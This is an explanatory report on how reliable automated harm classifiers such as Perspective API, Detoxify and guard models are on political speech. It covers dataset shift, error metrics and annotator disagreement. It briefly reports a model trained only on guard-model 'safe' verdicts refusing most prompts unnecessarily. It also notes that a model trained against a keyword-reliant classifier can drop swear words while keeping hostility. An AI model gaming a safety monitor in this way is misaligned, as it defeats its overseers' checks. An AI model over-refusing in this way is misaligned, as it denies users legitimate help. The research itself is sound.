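# How reliable automated harm classifiers are when they judge political speech they were not trained on

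## What harm classifiers are and the jobs they are given

A harm classifier is a computer model that takes a piece of text and returns a score or label for toxicity, hate speech or some other kind of harm. Social platforms and newspapers run harm classifiers on comments that are too numerous for staff to read in full. AI developers use them to filter language models' training data and to check the models' output. Nearly all harm classifiers are trained on labelled examples, and much of the labelled text is everyday online comment, such as arguments under news stories and quarrels between Wikipedia editors. Political speech only partly resembles this text, and people disagree about which political statements are harmful, so the classifiers' output may be less reliable for political speech.

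The best-known harm classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 and will close at the end of 2026. A website sends it a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for other traits such as insults, threats and profanity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* calls a comment toxic if its rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness would probably drive people out of the conversation. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 research papers that use or study the service, which handled 500 million requests a day at its peak.

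Hate speech differs from toxicity in that it attacks people for belonging to a group, usually one that a law or policy protects, such as a race or a religion. "The minister is a stupid liar" is toxic but is not hate speech. A courteous essay arguing that an ethnic minority should lose the vote would count as hate speech under many definitions. Hartmann and colleagues criticize some researchers for using toxicity scores to answer questions about hate speech or political incivility without mentioning the mismatch.

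### From a comment to a score

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) describes how comments from Wikipedia discussion pages became training data in the project that Perspective grew out of. The researchers started with 63 million comments posted on English Wikipedia from 2004 to 2015. Only about 1% of a random sample contained a personal attack, too few to train on, so they added comments that users had posted around the time Wikipedia blocked them for attacking others. Of the resulting 115,737 comments, 11.7% were attacks, more than ten times the share in the random sample.

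At least ten crowd workers then read each comment and answered whether it contained a personal attack or harassment. For the clown comment, say seven answer yes and three no. Such splits were common. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.45. The usual way to settle a split is a majority vote, which would give the clown comment the same training label as a comment that all ten workers called an attack. The alternative is to train on the fraction who answered yes, here 0.7. Wulczyn and colleagues tried both, and the classifiers trained on fractions were better even at predicting the majority's answer.

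Training adjusts a model until its output for each comment is close to the label, and the model may achieve this through a shortcut. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million labelled comments. Of these, 8% were toxic, but the share was 28% among comments that mentioned gay or lesbian people. A model trained on such data can lower its error by treating the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and the first version of Perspective's toxicity model did roughly that. On a set of simple test sentences, it scored a harmless sentence containing "gay" below a toxic sentence from the rest of the set only 57% of the time. The sixth version did so 84% of the time, after Jigsaw had added harmless examples to the training data.

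The finished model gives every new comment a number from 0 to 1. If the training labels were fractions, the number is the predicted share of annotators who would object. If they were majority votes, it is the probability that most annotators would object. Perspective's number can't be read either way, according to Hartmann and colleagues, because Jigsaw scaled it against a sample in which half the comments were toxic, and the proportion in real comment sections is very different.

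Someone must then choose a threshold above which a comment counts as harmful. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how this works in Talk, comment software for news sites. The default threshold is 0.8, and a commenter whose text scores higher gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, it goes to a moderator instead of appearing on the page.

### Three families of classifier

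Perspective is a toxicity model, one of a family that learns what counts as harmful from labelled examples. For its later version, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, used 38 million records drawn from comments that clients had sent to the service and human annotators had labelled. Far more of the data was in English than in any other language.

Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, is made by the moderation company Unitary. The page for *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, one of its three models, lists the training data as Civil Comments, in which up to ten annotators rated each comment from "Not Toxic" to "Very Toxic". *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) notes that these comments come from English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. In Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify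 Toxic Online Content*, Unitary staff warned that their models would probably fail on unfamiliar kinds of toxic language. They also found that "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scored 99.7% for toxicity, but 0.05% without the word "stupid".

A guard model is a language model that developers have tuned to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that the Qwen team at Alibaba trained on 1.19 million examples. Other Qwen models voted on the labels, and the team checked the results against a small set that people had labelled. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard can return "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy in force. In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) also took training labels from language models, and kept an example only if at least two of the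 three models chose the same category of harm. Wulczyn and colleagues could at least count disagreement among people, but it is hard to see in labels that come from models, because a two-to-one split among models doesn't show how people would split.

The third family needs no special training. An operator gives a general language model a policy in its instructions and asks it to judge content under that policy. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) did this with qwen3.5 and gemma4, under a policy that allows political criticism "even harsh or provocative". Qwen3.5 labelled crude remarks about public figures safe and cited that clause, while gemma4 marked a post as intolerant for using a slur against disabled people. Operators like this method because they can change the definition of harm by editing a paragraph. The drawback is that whoever writes the prompt now controls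 the definition, and few people keep careful records of prompt versions. Hartmann and colleagues raise this concern about guard models with editable policies.

### Filter, reward model, monitor

Harm classifiers are used to moderate what people post and to filter the data used to train language models. When Google launched Perspective, its *When computers learn to swear* suggested that publishers flag comments for their own moderators or show commenters a score as they type. Where a platform removes posts automatically, a false alarm silences someone, but that person can complain. Filters for AI training data are less visible. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits several, including a small toxicity classifier that was trained on Jigsaw's data and ships with the recipe for Dolma, an open training corpus. If such a filter wrongly drops a political pamphlet, the text is removed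 before the language model is trained, and nobody is there to object. If the filter misses abusive text, the model learns from it. Hartmann and colleagues add that developers have used Perspective both to filter the training data and to grade the finished model, a check that cannot reveal what the filter removed.

A reward model supplies the score that another model is trained to raise. Errors in the score spread because training changes the other model's behaviour to fit them. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using only "safe" verdicts from Qwen3Guard as the reward, and then tested it on mostly harmful prompts with a separate, larger model as judge. Safe replies rose from 47.5% to 99.7%, and refusals rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3% with 86.5% of replies still safe, so many of the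 earlier refusals had been unnecessary. A reward model that misclassified political criticism as harmful could train a language model to avoid politics in the same way.

A monitor checks a system while it runs. Choi and colleagues describe guard models that check prompts and replies so that an operator can block or flag them. One version of Qwen3Guard scores a reply piece by piece as the language model produces it. A false alarm blocks a legitimate answer or uses up a reviewer's time. A miss is more serious than it appears, because reviewers who read only flagged text will never see it.

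### What is unfamiliar about political speech

The news-site comments in Civil Comments stop in 2017, so they do not cover politicians, parties and slogans that emerged later. A political name that appeared mostly in angry threads may have acquired the same false association with toxicity that "gay" had. Jigsaw looked for this problem with identity words, but the list of identities that Borkan and colleagues showed to annotators covers gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability, and includes no parties, ideologies or politicians.

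Guard models are built from more recent language models, so they should handle new names better. They may still miss specialized meanings. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, and a general-purpose guard model may pass the request because it misses this meaning. Coded political slogans plausibly cause the same problem, though Choi and colleagues studied only finance, medicine and law.

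Quotation also makes classification difficult, because journalists and opponents repeat insults in order to condemn them. Wulczyn and colleagues foresaw this and included a separate answer in their questionnaire for attacks that a comment only reports or quotes. They collected those answers but did not use them, so a quoted insult could enter the training data with the same label as an original one. Sarcasm is difficult to detect without context. Perspective receives a short text with no speaker, target or earlier conversation, so a sarcastic compliment to a senator looks sincere.

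Some political criticism is both rude and legitimate. A toxicity model that gives a high score to "this president is a corrupt fool" is working as intended, because the comment is rude. Someone who treats that score as grounds for removing the comment is making a mistake.

Many definitions of hate speech leave out political groups. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) gives a general language model two alternative moderation policies. The permissive policy removes only text that dehumanises people for characteristics "such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, or disability". It would probably allow a post calling a party's voters vermin, although "such as" leaves room for other characteristics. The strict policy removes disrespect toward "any person or group", so it would remove the same post.

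### Counting errors

Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, where false alarms and misses are equally numerous, and reported enough to reconstruct the counts. For 100,000 ordinary Wikipedia comments, 900 of them attacks, the classifier's results would be roughly these:

| | Annotators: attack | Annotators: no attack | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier flags the comment | 567 | 333 | 900 |
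| Classifier passes the comment | 333 | 98,767 | 99,100 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are attacks, which here is 567 of 900, or 0.63. Recall is the share of attacks that the classifier flags, which at this threshold is also 567 of 900. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is low when either one is low, so a classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18.

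Precision depends on how common harm is, even if the classifier's error rates on harmful and harmless comments stay the same. If attacks were ten times rarer, the same classifier would catch about 57 of 90 attacks and flag about 336 harmless comments, for a precision of 0.14.

Accuracy is nearly useless here because the classifier in the table is right 99.3% of the time, and one that never flagged anything would be right 99.1% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest possible gain over chance. In the table that is (0.9933 − 0.9822) ÷ (1 − 0.9822), or about 0.63. Kappa can also measure agreement between two people. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two annotators looking for personal attacks agreed on 96 of 100 comments, but their kappa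 was 0.69.

Average precision does not depend on a threshold. All texts are sorted from the highest score to the lowest, precision is calculated from the top of the list down to each harmful text, and the average precision is the mean of those values. If the only two harmful texts rank first and fourth, the values are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75. A random order gives roughly the share of harmful texts in the sample, so an average precision of 0.5 is about what chance would give if half the texts are harmful, but far better than chance if 1% are.

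### Validity and consistency

All these figures compare a classifier with labels or with another judge. Validity is a separate question of whether the score measures what its user thinks it measures. Consistency means only that the same text gets the same verdict across classifiers, versions or runs. Perspective and Detoxify could agree on every line of a campaign speech and both be wrong, since both learned from labels collected under Jigsaw's scheme. Hartmann and colleagues argue that, for the same reason, success on a test with such labels shows that a classifier follows the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity. They also find that the scheme is inconsistent, because Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but annotators could mark a comment as toxic on either ground alone.

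When two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong unless their definitions of harm differ, in which case both may be right. Qwen3Guard's policy has a category for politically sensitive topics, which covers demonstrably false claims about governments, historical events or public figures that could deceive the public. On the Qwen team's Chinese-language test of political prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored an F1 of 88.6 out of 100, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8. The Qwen team wrote both the category and the test, so the gap probably reflects differences in policy at least as much as differences in skill.

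## What theory predicts when a classifier meets unfamiliar text

Developers usually test a harm classifier on texts they held back from its training collection. The results carry over to political speech only if political speech resembles that collection. A mismatch is called dataset shift. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2011) defines it as any difference between training and use in how often each combination of text and label occurs. Researchers can use learning theory to predict a good deal about which shifts make a classifier less reliable and which of these problems more training data would fix.

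### Changes in the texts, in how common harm is, and in what counts as harm

In covariate shift, the texts change but the right label for any given text does not. Suppose a classifier trained on comments under news stories is used on parliamentary speeches. "The honourable member has only a distant acquaintance with the truth" is an insult in a form that few online commenters use. People would label it the same way in either setting, but the classifier's training data contains few similar examples.

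Covariate shift can occur even within one dataset. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) compared a model's accuracy on comments that mention women in the Civil Comments dataset with its accuracy on the rest. At least one sizeable subgroup lost more than 5% in accuracy because the texts differed, with no sign that the labelling differed too. The paper suggests that the mix of topics, including race and political ideology, may explain the loss.

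In prior shift, the share of harmful texts changes, but harmful and harmless texts each look as they did before. After a political assassination, for example, threats might triple as a share of posts about politicians but be worded much like earlier threats. The classifier's threshold, which suited the old share, would then be wrong for the new one.

In concept shift, the definition of harm changes, so the same text needs a different label. "Greens are vermin" is hate speech under the annotation guidelines in *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), but not under a policy that protects only groups such as races and religions. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) describes similar conflicts among laws, platform rules and research datasets over which groups to protect and how severe an attack must be. Language can also change while the definition stays the same. *Hatevolution*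 (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for ham that became a political insult.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues call concept shift the hardest of these to handle. They also mention cases in which the texts and the labelling rule change together, which they considered rare and, at the time, impossible to solve. Such cases may not be rare for political speech, because moving a classifier from a newspaper's comment section to a social platform changes both the texts and the policy.

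### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do after a shift. They call the training setting the source domain and the setting of use the target domain. Each domain consists of a distribution of texts and a rule for labelling them. Leaving out a correction for sample size, the bound for any classifier is:

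target error ≤ source error + ½ d + λ

Source error is the share of texts that the classifier gets wrong in the training setting. The distance d depends on the texts and on the family of models under consideration, but not on the labels. Any two models in the family have one rate of disagreement on source texts and another on target texts. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½ d. Researchers can approximate d by training a separate classifier to tell source texts from target texts. Higher accuracy on this task indicates a larger distance.

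The last term, λ, is the joint error, which is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in the family can reach.

The bound follows from comparing the classifier with the best joint model, which has the smallest sum of source and target error rates. On target texts, the classifier can be wrong only where the best joint model is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d higher on target texts than on source texts. On source texts, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and ½ d gives the bound.

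More labelled comments can reduce the source error, and comments that look more like political speech can reduce the distance, but neither lowers λ if the labelling rules conflict. Suppose both domains contain the same texts, and 10% of them are attacks on a party's supporters. The source annotators called these attacks harmless, while the target policy counts them as hate speech. A model gives each text one verdict, and for these texts that verdict is wrong in one domain or the other, so λ is at least 10%. A classifier that has learned the source rule perfectly has a target error of exactly 10%, and more source labels would not reduce it.

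Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, construct an extreme case of this. Their source texts are numbers between −1 and 0, and the upper half are positive examples. Their target texts are numbers between 1 and 2, and the lower half are positive. A simple model that labels everything between −0.5 and 1.5 as positive makes no errors on either set. Zhao and colleagues then slide both sets onto the interval from 0 to 1, imitating a popular technique that makes two domains look alike so that a classifier trained on one will work on the other. The distance between the domains falls to zero, but every number that is positive in one is now negative in the other. Any model's error rates on the two domains now add up to 100%, so reducing its errors on the source increases its errors on the target.

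The original numbers contained a clue to which domain they came from, and sliding them removed it. A harm classifier that receives only the words "Greens are vermin" also has no clue to which policy applies, since the words are the same under every policy. A general language model with the policy in its prompt has that information and can in principle apply either rule, though it still has to follow the policy it is given.

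Labels from the target domain help, and few may be needed. Ben-David and colleagues worked through a case with a fairly simple model, based on 1,600 words and phrases, and a fixed distance between domains. With more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, under their theory it is best to ignore the source data, even if the supply is infinite.

### When harm is rare

In the Wikipedia example, precision fell as attacks became rarer. The drop can be even larger between a balanced test set and a real platform. The table shows a hypothetical classifier with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate (it flags 5% of harmless posts) applied to two sets of 100,000 posts. Half the posts in the first set are hateful, compared with 0.7% in the second, the average share that Tonneau and colleagues found in random samples of tweets.

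| | Half hateful | 0.7% hateful |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hateful posts | 50,000 | 700 |
| Correct flags (80% of hateful posts) | 40,000 | 560 |
| Harmless posts | 50,000 | 99,300 |
| False flags (5% of harmless posts) | 2,500 | 4,965 |
| Precision | 94% | 10% |

On the balanced set, 94% of the posts the classifier flags are hate speech, compared with only one in ten on the realistic set. To reach 94% precision on the realistic set, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.035%, which means wrongly flagging about one harmless post in 2,800.

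Researchers still use balanced test sets. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tests language models given political personas, uses equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful texts for each of ten target groups. This is a sensible way to compare groups, but precision on such a test is a poor estimate of precision on a real platform. Even the 10% in the table may be optimistic for political posts, because it assumes that the false-positive rate stays at 5%, and heated but legitimate criticism is probably easier to mistake for hate speech than the average harmless post.

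A change in how common hateful posts are can also look like a change in language. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. The best was GPT-4o, a 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced, and its F1 for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts. The researchers argue that declines like this happen because models rely on older word associations, such as "gammon" with ham.

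The paper's own results suggest that GPT-4o's decline has another cause, a fall in the share of hateful posts in the sample. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, seems to have labeled almost every post harmless, and its scores imply that the hateful share fell from about 50% to about 29% over the period. If GPT-4o's recall and false-positive rate had stayed at their 2017 levels, this fall alone would have lowered its F1 to roughly 0.64. Evolving language may therefore explain only a small part of the decline.

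### The limit set by disagreement

So far we have assumed that each domain has a single correct labelling rule. But people within a domain often disagree about labels, which limits how well any classifier can match them.

Suppose two equally large groups judge the same 100 posts and disagree on 30 of them. A classifier can match both groups on the 70 posts where they agree, but on each of the other 30, a yes-or-no verdict can match only one group. At best, the classifier matches 170 of the 200 judgements, or 85%. It could reach that average by matching one group on all 100 posts and the other on 70, or by matching each group on 85. If one group is larger, the average can be higher because matching that group's judgements satisfies more people. For example, if 70% of people are in one group, a classifier that always matches that group reaches an average of 91%, but the minority still finds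 it wrong on 30 of the 100 posts.

This is another form of the conflict behind λ. If one group supplied the training labels and the other group uses the platform, users will consider 30% of the classifier's decisions wrong even if it learned its labels perfectly.

The same reasoning applies to individual texts. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) gives the general formula, in which the lowest possible error on a text is the share of people who do not hold the most common view of it. If seven people in ten call a comment an attack, the best verdict is still wrong for the other three. The average of this share over a dataset is the part of a classifier's error that no better model could remove.

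Inoshita estimated how much of a classifier's error is unavoidable, using a dataset of 10,753 texts that five annotators had each judged for offensiveness. A publicly available classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 33% of the time. By a cautious estimate, 14 of those 33 percentage points, or about 40% of the error, were unavoidable. Other methods put the unavoidable share at more than 60%.

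The estimates vary so much partly because most datasets have few annotators per text. If 20% of people would object to a post, three random annotators will still be unanimous about 52% of the time, and the disagreement will not appear in the data. Carelessness, by contrast, adds disagreement that reflects nobody's considered view. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxicity in context, annotators at first gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed their differences, corrected errors and set aside answers that could both be right, the figure was at least 72% for every question.

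Some disagreement remains after this kind of scrutiny. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset whose annotators labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They looked at posts that annotators agreed were harmful but split between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators had at least half of their highlighted words in common. These pairs were apparently reacting to the same words but disagreeing about whether they made the post hateful or offensive.

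Classifiers look much better than they are when tests ignore real disagreement among annotators. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites a toxicity task on which a classifier had a ROC AUC of 0.95, meaning a 95% chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. When the test accounted for annotators who disagreed with the majority, the score fell to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

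The ceiling applies to how often a classifier agrees with people, which is different from how often it is correct. If a policy is clear and one group has misread it, a classifier could apply the policy perfectly and still match the two groups only 85% of the time on average. With political speech, people often dispute the policy itself, so low agreement can't always be blamed on misreading.

### Shortcuts and misleading confidence

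Shortcut learning means relying on features that happen to predict the training labels, as early versions of Perspective did with the word "gay". Profanity and the names of minority groups are likely shortcuts because both are common in abusive comments.

Suppose half the posts in a training set are hateful, and 90% of the hateful posts and 10% of the harmless ones contain a swear word or the name of a minority. A model that looks only for those words is right 90% of the time, and it will do equally well on held-back posts from the same source. Now suppose such words appear in 30% of hateful political texts, because many extremists write politely, and in 40% of harmless ones, because angry citizens swear and campaigners name the groups they defend. The model's recall drops to 30% and its false-positive rate rises to 40%, neither of which the original test would have revealed. A text it flags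 is now less likely to be hateful than one it passes.

These numbers are invented, but real classifiers do rely on shortcuts. Girón and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained on one hate-speech dataset relied heavily on keywords and did much worse on other datasets. Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced a word in each of 341 sentences with a newly coined term that left the meaning unchanged. Six of the 20 models they tested changed their verdict on more than 10% of the sentences, while GPT-4o did so on 9.4% and Perspective on 2.9%. Relying on keywords does more damage when a language model is trained to lower the classifier's score, because the model can learn to drop the swear words and keep the hostility.

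Trusting only confident verdicts and sending the rest to a person can miss such mistakes under shift. One reason is that hateful posts may be rarer on a platform than in the sample used to set the scores. Suppose that on a half-hateful sample, nine in ten posts with a score of 0.9 are hateful. If only 0.7% of posts on a platform are hateful, and nothing else has changed, about 6% of posts with that score are hateful. Jigsaw set Perspective's scale on a sample that was half toxic, so the same kind of correction applies to its scores.

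Shortcuts also produce confident errors. Many classifiers in effect add up the evidence from different features and convert the total into a probability. If a text with no insults scores 0.05 and each insult multiplies the odds of harm by about seven, a text with one insult scores 0.27 and a text with three scores 0.95. A news report that quotes three insults from a rally also scores 0.95, even if the training data contained no news reports. The score depends on how strongly the familiar features are present, so it does not drop just because the text as a whole is unfamiliar.

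A classifier can be confidently wrong even on text similar to its training data. Muhumuza and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on HateXplain's majority labels and tested it on other posts from the same dataset. It was right on 80% of the posts where all three annotators agreed and on 58% of the others. On posts where the annotators had split two to one between "hateful" and "offensive", its wrong answers had an average confidence of 0.71, although at most one of the three annotators had chosen the same answer. Training it on the share of annotators who chose each label lowered this confidence to 0.65 without significantly changing accuracy. A version that modelled each annotator separately was less confident, at 0.50, but also less accurate on the disputed posts. An operator who sends only low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would miss many of these errors.

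### Why the theory gives no error rate

The theory does not show how large the errors on political speech are, because the bound of Ben-David and colleagues is an upper limit and the true error may be far below it. When they applied their theory to Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target domain, the distance from book reviews was so large that the bound did not give a useful estimate of the error. It still helped them predict which sources would work better than others and choose how much weight to give source examples relative to target examples. They could also neglect λ because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for books and clothes, but researchers cannot assume that definitions of hate speech are as consistent. Measuring λ requires labelled text from the target domain, and Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of it would not need to adapt a classifier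 from elsewhere.

Unlabelled political text is plentiful, but it cannot replace labels. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved that, without labelled target examples, an unchanged labelling rule is not enough to guarantee success. A guarantee also requires that the training and target texts be similar and that some single model do well in both domains. They also examined a common remedy, giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target texts. For some pairs of tasks that look identical in all the available data, this remedy greatly improves the classifier on one task and badly harms it on the other.

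Researchers can't estimate even the prevalence of harm from unlabelled texts without further assumptions. Tasche (2023) explains that different combinations of texts and labels can fit the same unlabelled texts equally well. If a classifier flags twice as many posts after an election, hate speech may have doubled, or people may be arguing more fiercely about politics. To find out which, someone has to read and label a sample of the posts.

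## Surveys of the people who write the labels

To find out how much annotators' political views affect their labels of political posts, researchers show the same texts to many annotators, ask about their backgrounds and beliefs, and check whether the answers predict which texts each person objects to. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two such surveys of American crowd workers.

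### Who objects to what

In the first survey, 641 people rated the same 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, five were in African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words but no slurs. Sap and colleagues did not set out to test political speech, but some of the anti-Black posts come close to it, such as the politely worded political complaint "Where is white history month?"

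The participants also answered questions about seven attitudes: racist beliefs, traditionalism, empathy, altruism, support for the freedom to say offensive things, belief that hate speech is harmful, and belief that there is one correct way to use English. The scale for racist beliefs covers resentment of minorities and denial that racial inequality exists. The table shows how four of these attitudes, and political leaning, correlated with people's average ratings. A dash means Sap and colleagues reported no significant correlation.

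| | Anti-Black posts: offensive | African American English: racist | Swearing: offensive |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |

Conservatives tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, and the swearing more offensive, so no single correction to every conservative's ratings would bring the two groups together. The differences were tiny for posts in African American English. The figure of 0.08 for conservatives fell just short of statistical significance, and no attitude predicted how offensive people found these posts.

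Based on squared correlations, political leaning accounts for about 14% of the variation in people's average ratings of the anti-Black posts and 3% for the posts with swearing. Racist beliefs predicted ratings of the anti-Black posts better than political leaning did, accounting for 26% of the variation. Annotators' own race made less difference. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average, and white participants rated them 3.59. All these figures describe averages over five posts. Single labels are noisier, so political leaning would account for less of the variation in them.

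The second survey, in which 173 annotators rated 571 posts, was closer to how real datasets are made. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. People with stronger racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive and less racist, but this time Sap and colleagues reported no significant link with political leaning. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist, a clearer pattern than in the first survey. Some of the posts also contained swearing or reclaimed slurs, which may be why.

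Sap and colleagues compared the ratings from the second survey with scores from Perspective API as it stood around 2021. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. The gap suggests that Perspective's training labels reflected the first group's outlook more than the second's, but it was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot. Both correlations are low, which is unsurprising because Perspective scores rudeness rather than racism. On posts in African American English, its scores were significantly closer to the racism ratings of women than of men, and closer to those of traditionalists and language purists than of other annotators.

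Members of a targeted group sometimes object less than outsiders do. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of targeted groups with ratings from everyone else. Outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but they rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. A pool of annotators with few members of the targeted group could therefore miss some attacks and object to posts that the group finds harmless.

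### Judging offence and judging political stance

Political scientists also use annotators to record what a text or image conveys, for example whether a party supports a tax. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) examined two such projects, one with images from the United States and one with Dutch text. It found statistically significant differences between annotators' labels by gender and by political identity on a range of tasks. Statistically significant differences can still be too small to matter, and an experiment on political stance suggests that some are very small.

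For *Whose truth is it anyway?*, van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,000 people in the Netherlands in May 2022 and repeated it with 2,000 Americans in January 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance only for the Dutch experiment. Participants read sentences on four issues and answered whether the party in each sentence was in favour, against or taking no stance. Some participants saw clear sentences, such as the Republicans saying that immigration should become more difficult, while others saw vague ones, such as the Republicans saying only that many immigrants were crossing the border. In half the conditions, the researchers replaced the party's name with an X.

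In the main test, readers far from a party on the left–right scale did not misread it more often than readers close to it, so the test gave no evidence that ideology distorts reading. The estimated effect of ideological distance was close to zero in both countries. In the Netherlands, it implied a difference of at most two percentage points between the nearest and the most distant readers. Three other ways of measuring ideology gave the same result.

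Ideology affected people's answers more when the sentences were vague. Van der Velden and colleagues first used a strict scoring, in which "no stance" was the only right answer to a vague sentence. After registering the study, they added a lenient scoring that also accepted a reasonable guess. The chance of a right answer differed between the ideologically nearest and most distant readers by about ten percentage points in the Netherlands under strict scoring, and by about five in the United States under lenient scoring. The paper describes the direction of these two effects inconsistently, so they are weak evidence for any particular bias. In an exploratory analysis, people read a stance into a vague sentence about 85% of the time when they saw the party's name and 80% when an X replaced it.

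Annotators' ideology therefore seems to matter little when they identify a clearly stated position. It mattered more in Sap and colleagues' first survey, although the anti-Black posts in it were not especially hard to understand. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but a likely explanation is that liberals and conservatives understood the posts in much the same way and disagreed about how bad they were. If so, clearer wording or more context would help annotators judge stance more than it would help them judge offence.

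### Groups and individuals

A difference between groups of annotators can come from a few unusual people. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, the 2023 paper that introduced the POPQUORN dataset, found that Black annotators rated the same Reddit comments as significantly more offensive than other annotators did, while men and women did not differ. The analysis accounted for how offensive each comment was, but not for how strict each annotator was.

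In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) repeated the analysis and gave each annotator a personal baseline. About 260 people had supplied some 13,000 ratings, roughly 50 each. If an analysis treats one strict person's 50 ratings as independent, a chance difference between small groups can appear statistically significant. With the baselines, the estimated effect for Black annotators barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19 points on a five-point scale, but its standard error more than tripled and the effect was no longer significant. The same happened to every other demographic effect in the original model.

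The rise in the standard error also implies that some annotators are consistently stricter than others, for reasons that their gender, race, age and education do not explain. By the usual formula for clustered data, these differences make up roughly a quarter of the variation that remains after controlling for those four characteristics and for the comments themselves.

Maurer and colleagues then analysed four datasets using a method that also accounts for the wording of each comment. One was a hate-speech dataset with 1,385 annotators whose political ideology was recorded. Neither ideology nor any other single characteristic had a clear effect on the ratings, but ideology did matter in combination with age. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. When the researchers split the annotators of another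 dataset into two demographically similar groups, only about half of the effects appeared in both.

Maurer and colleagues' method pushes small or uncertain effects toward zero, and the model for the hate-speech dataset had 677 possible effects to sort through, so it could easily have missed a modest political difference. But other studies have also found little connection between annotators' characteristics and their labels. According to Maurer and colleagues, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), which used toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators, found no convincing evidence that demographic information helps a model predict individual labels. It considered gender, age, education and sexual orientation, but not politics. Maurer and colleagues also list *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, by Biester, Sharma and colleagues, among the studies that found no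 differences between groups. A pilot study of sexism labels, *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence*, found no correlation between the labels and annotators' underlying attitudes. Personality may explain some of what demographics do not. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) found that extraversion and agreeableness affected how people answered questions about hateful content.

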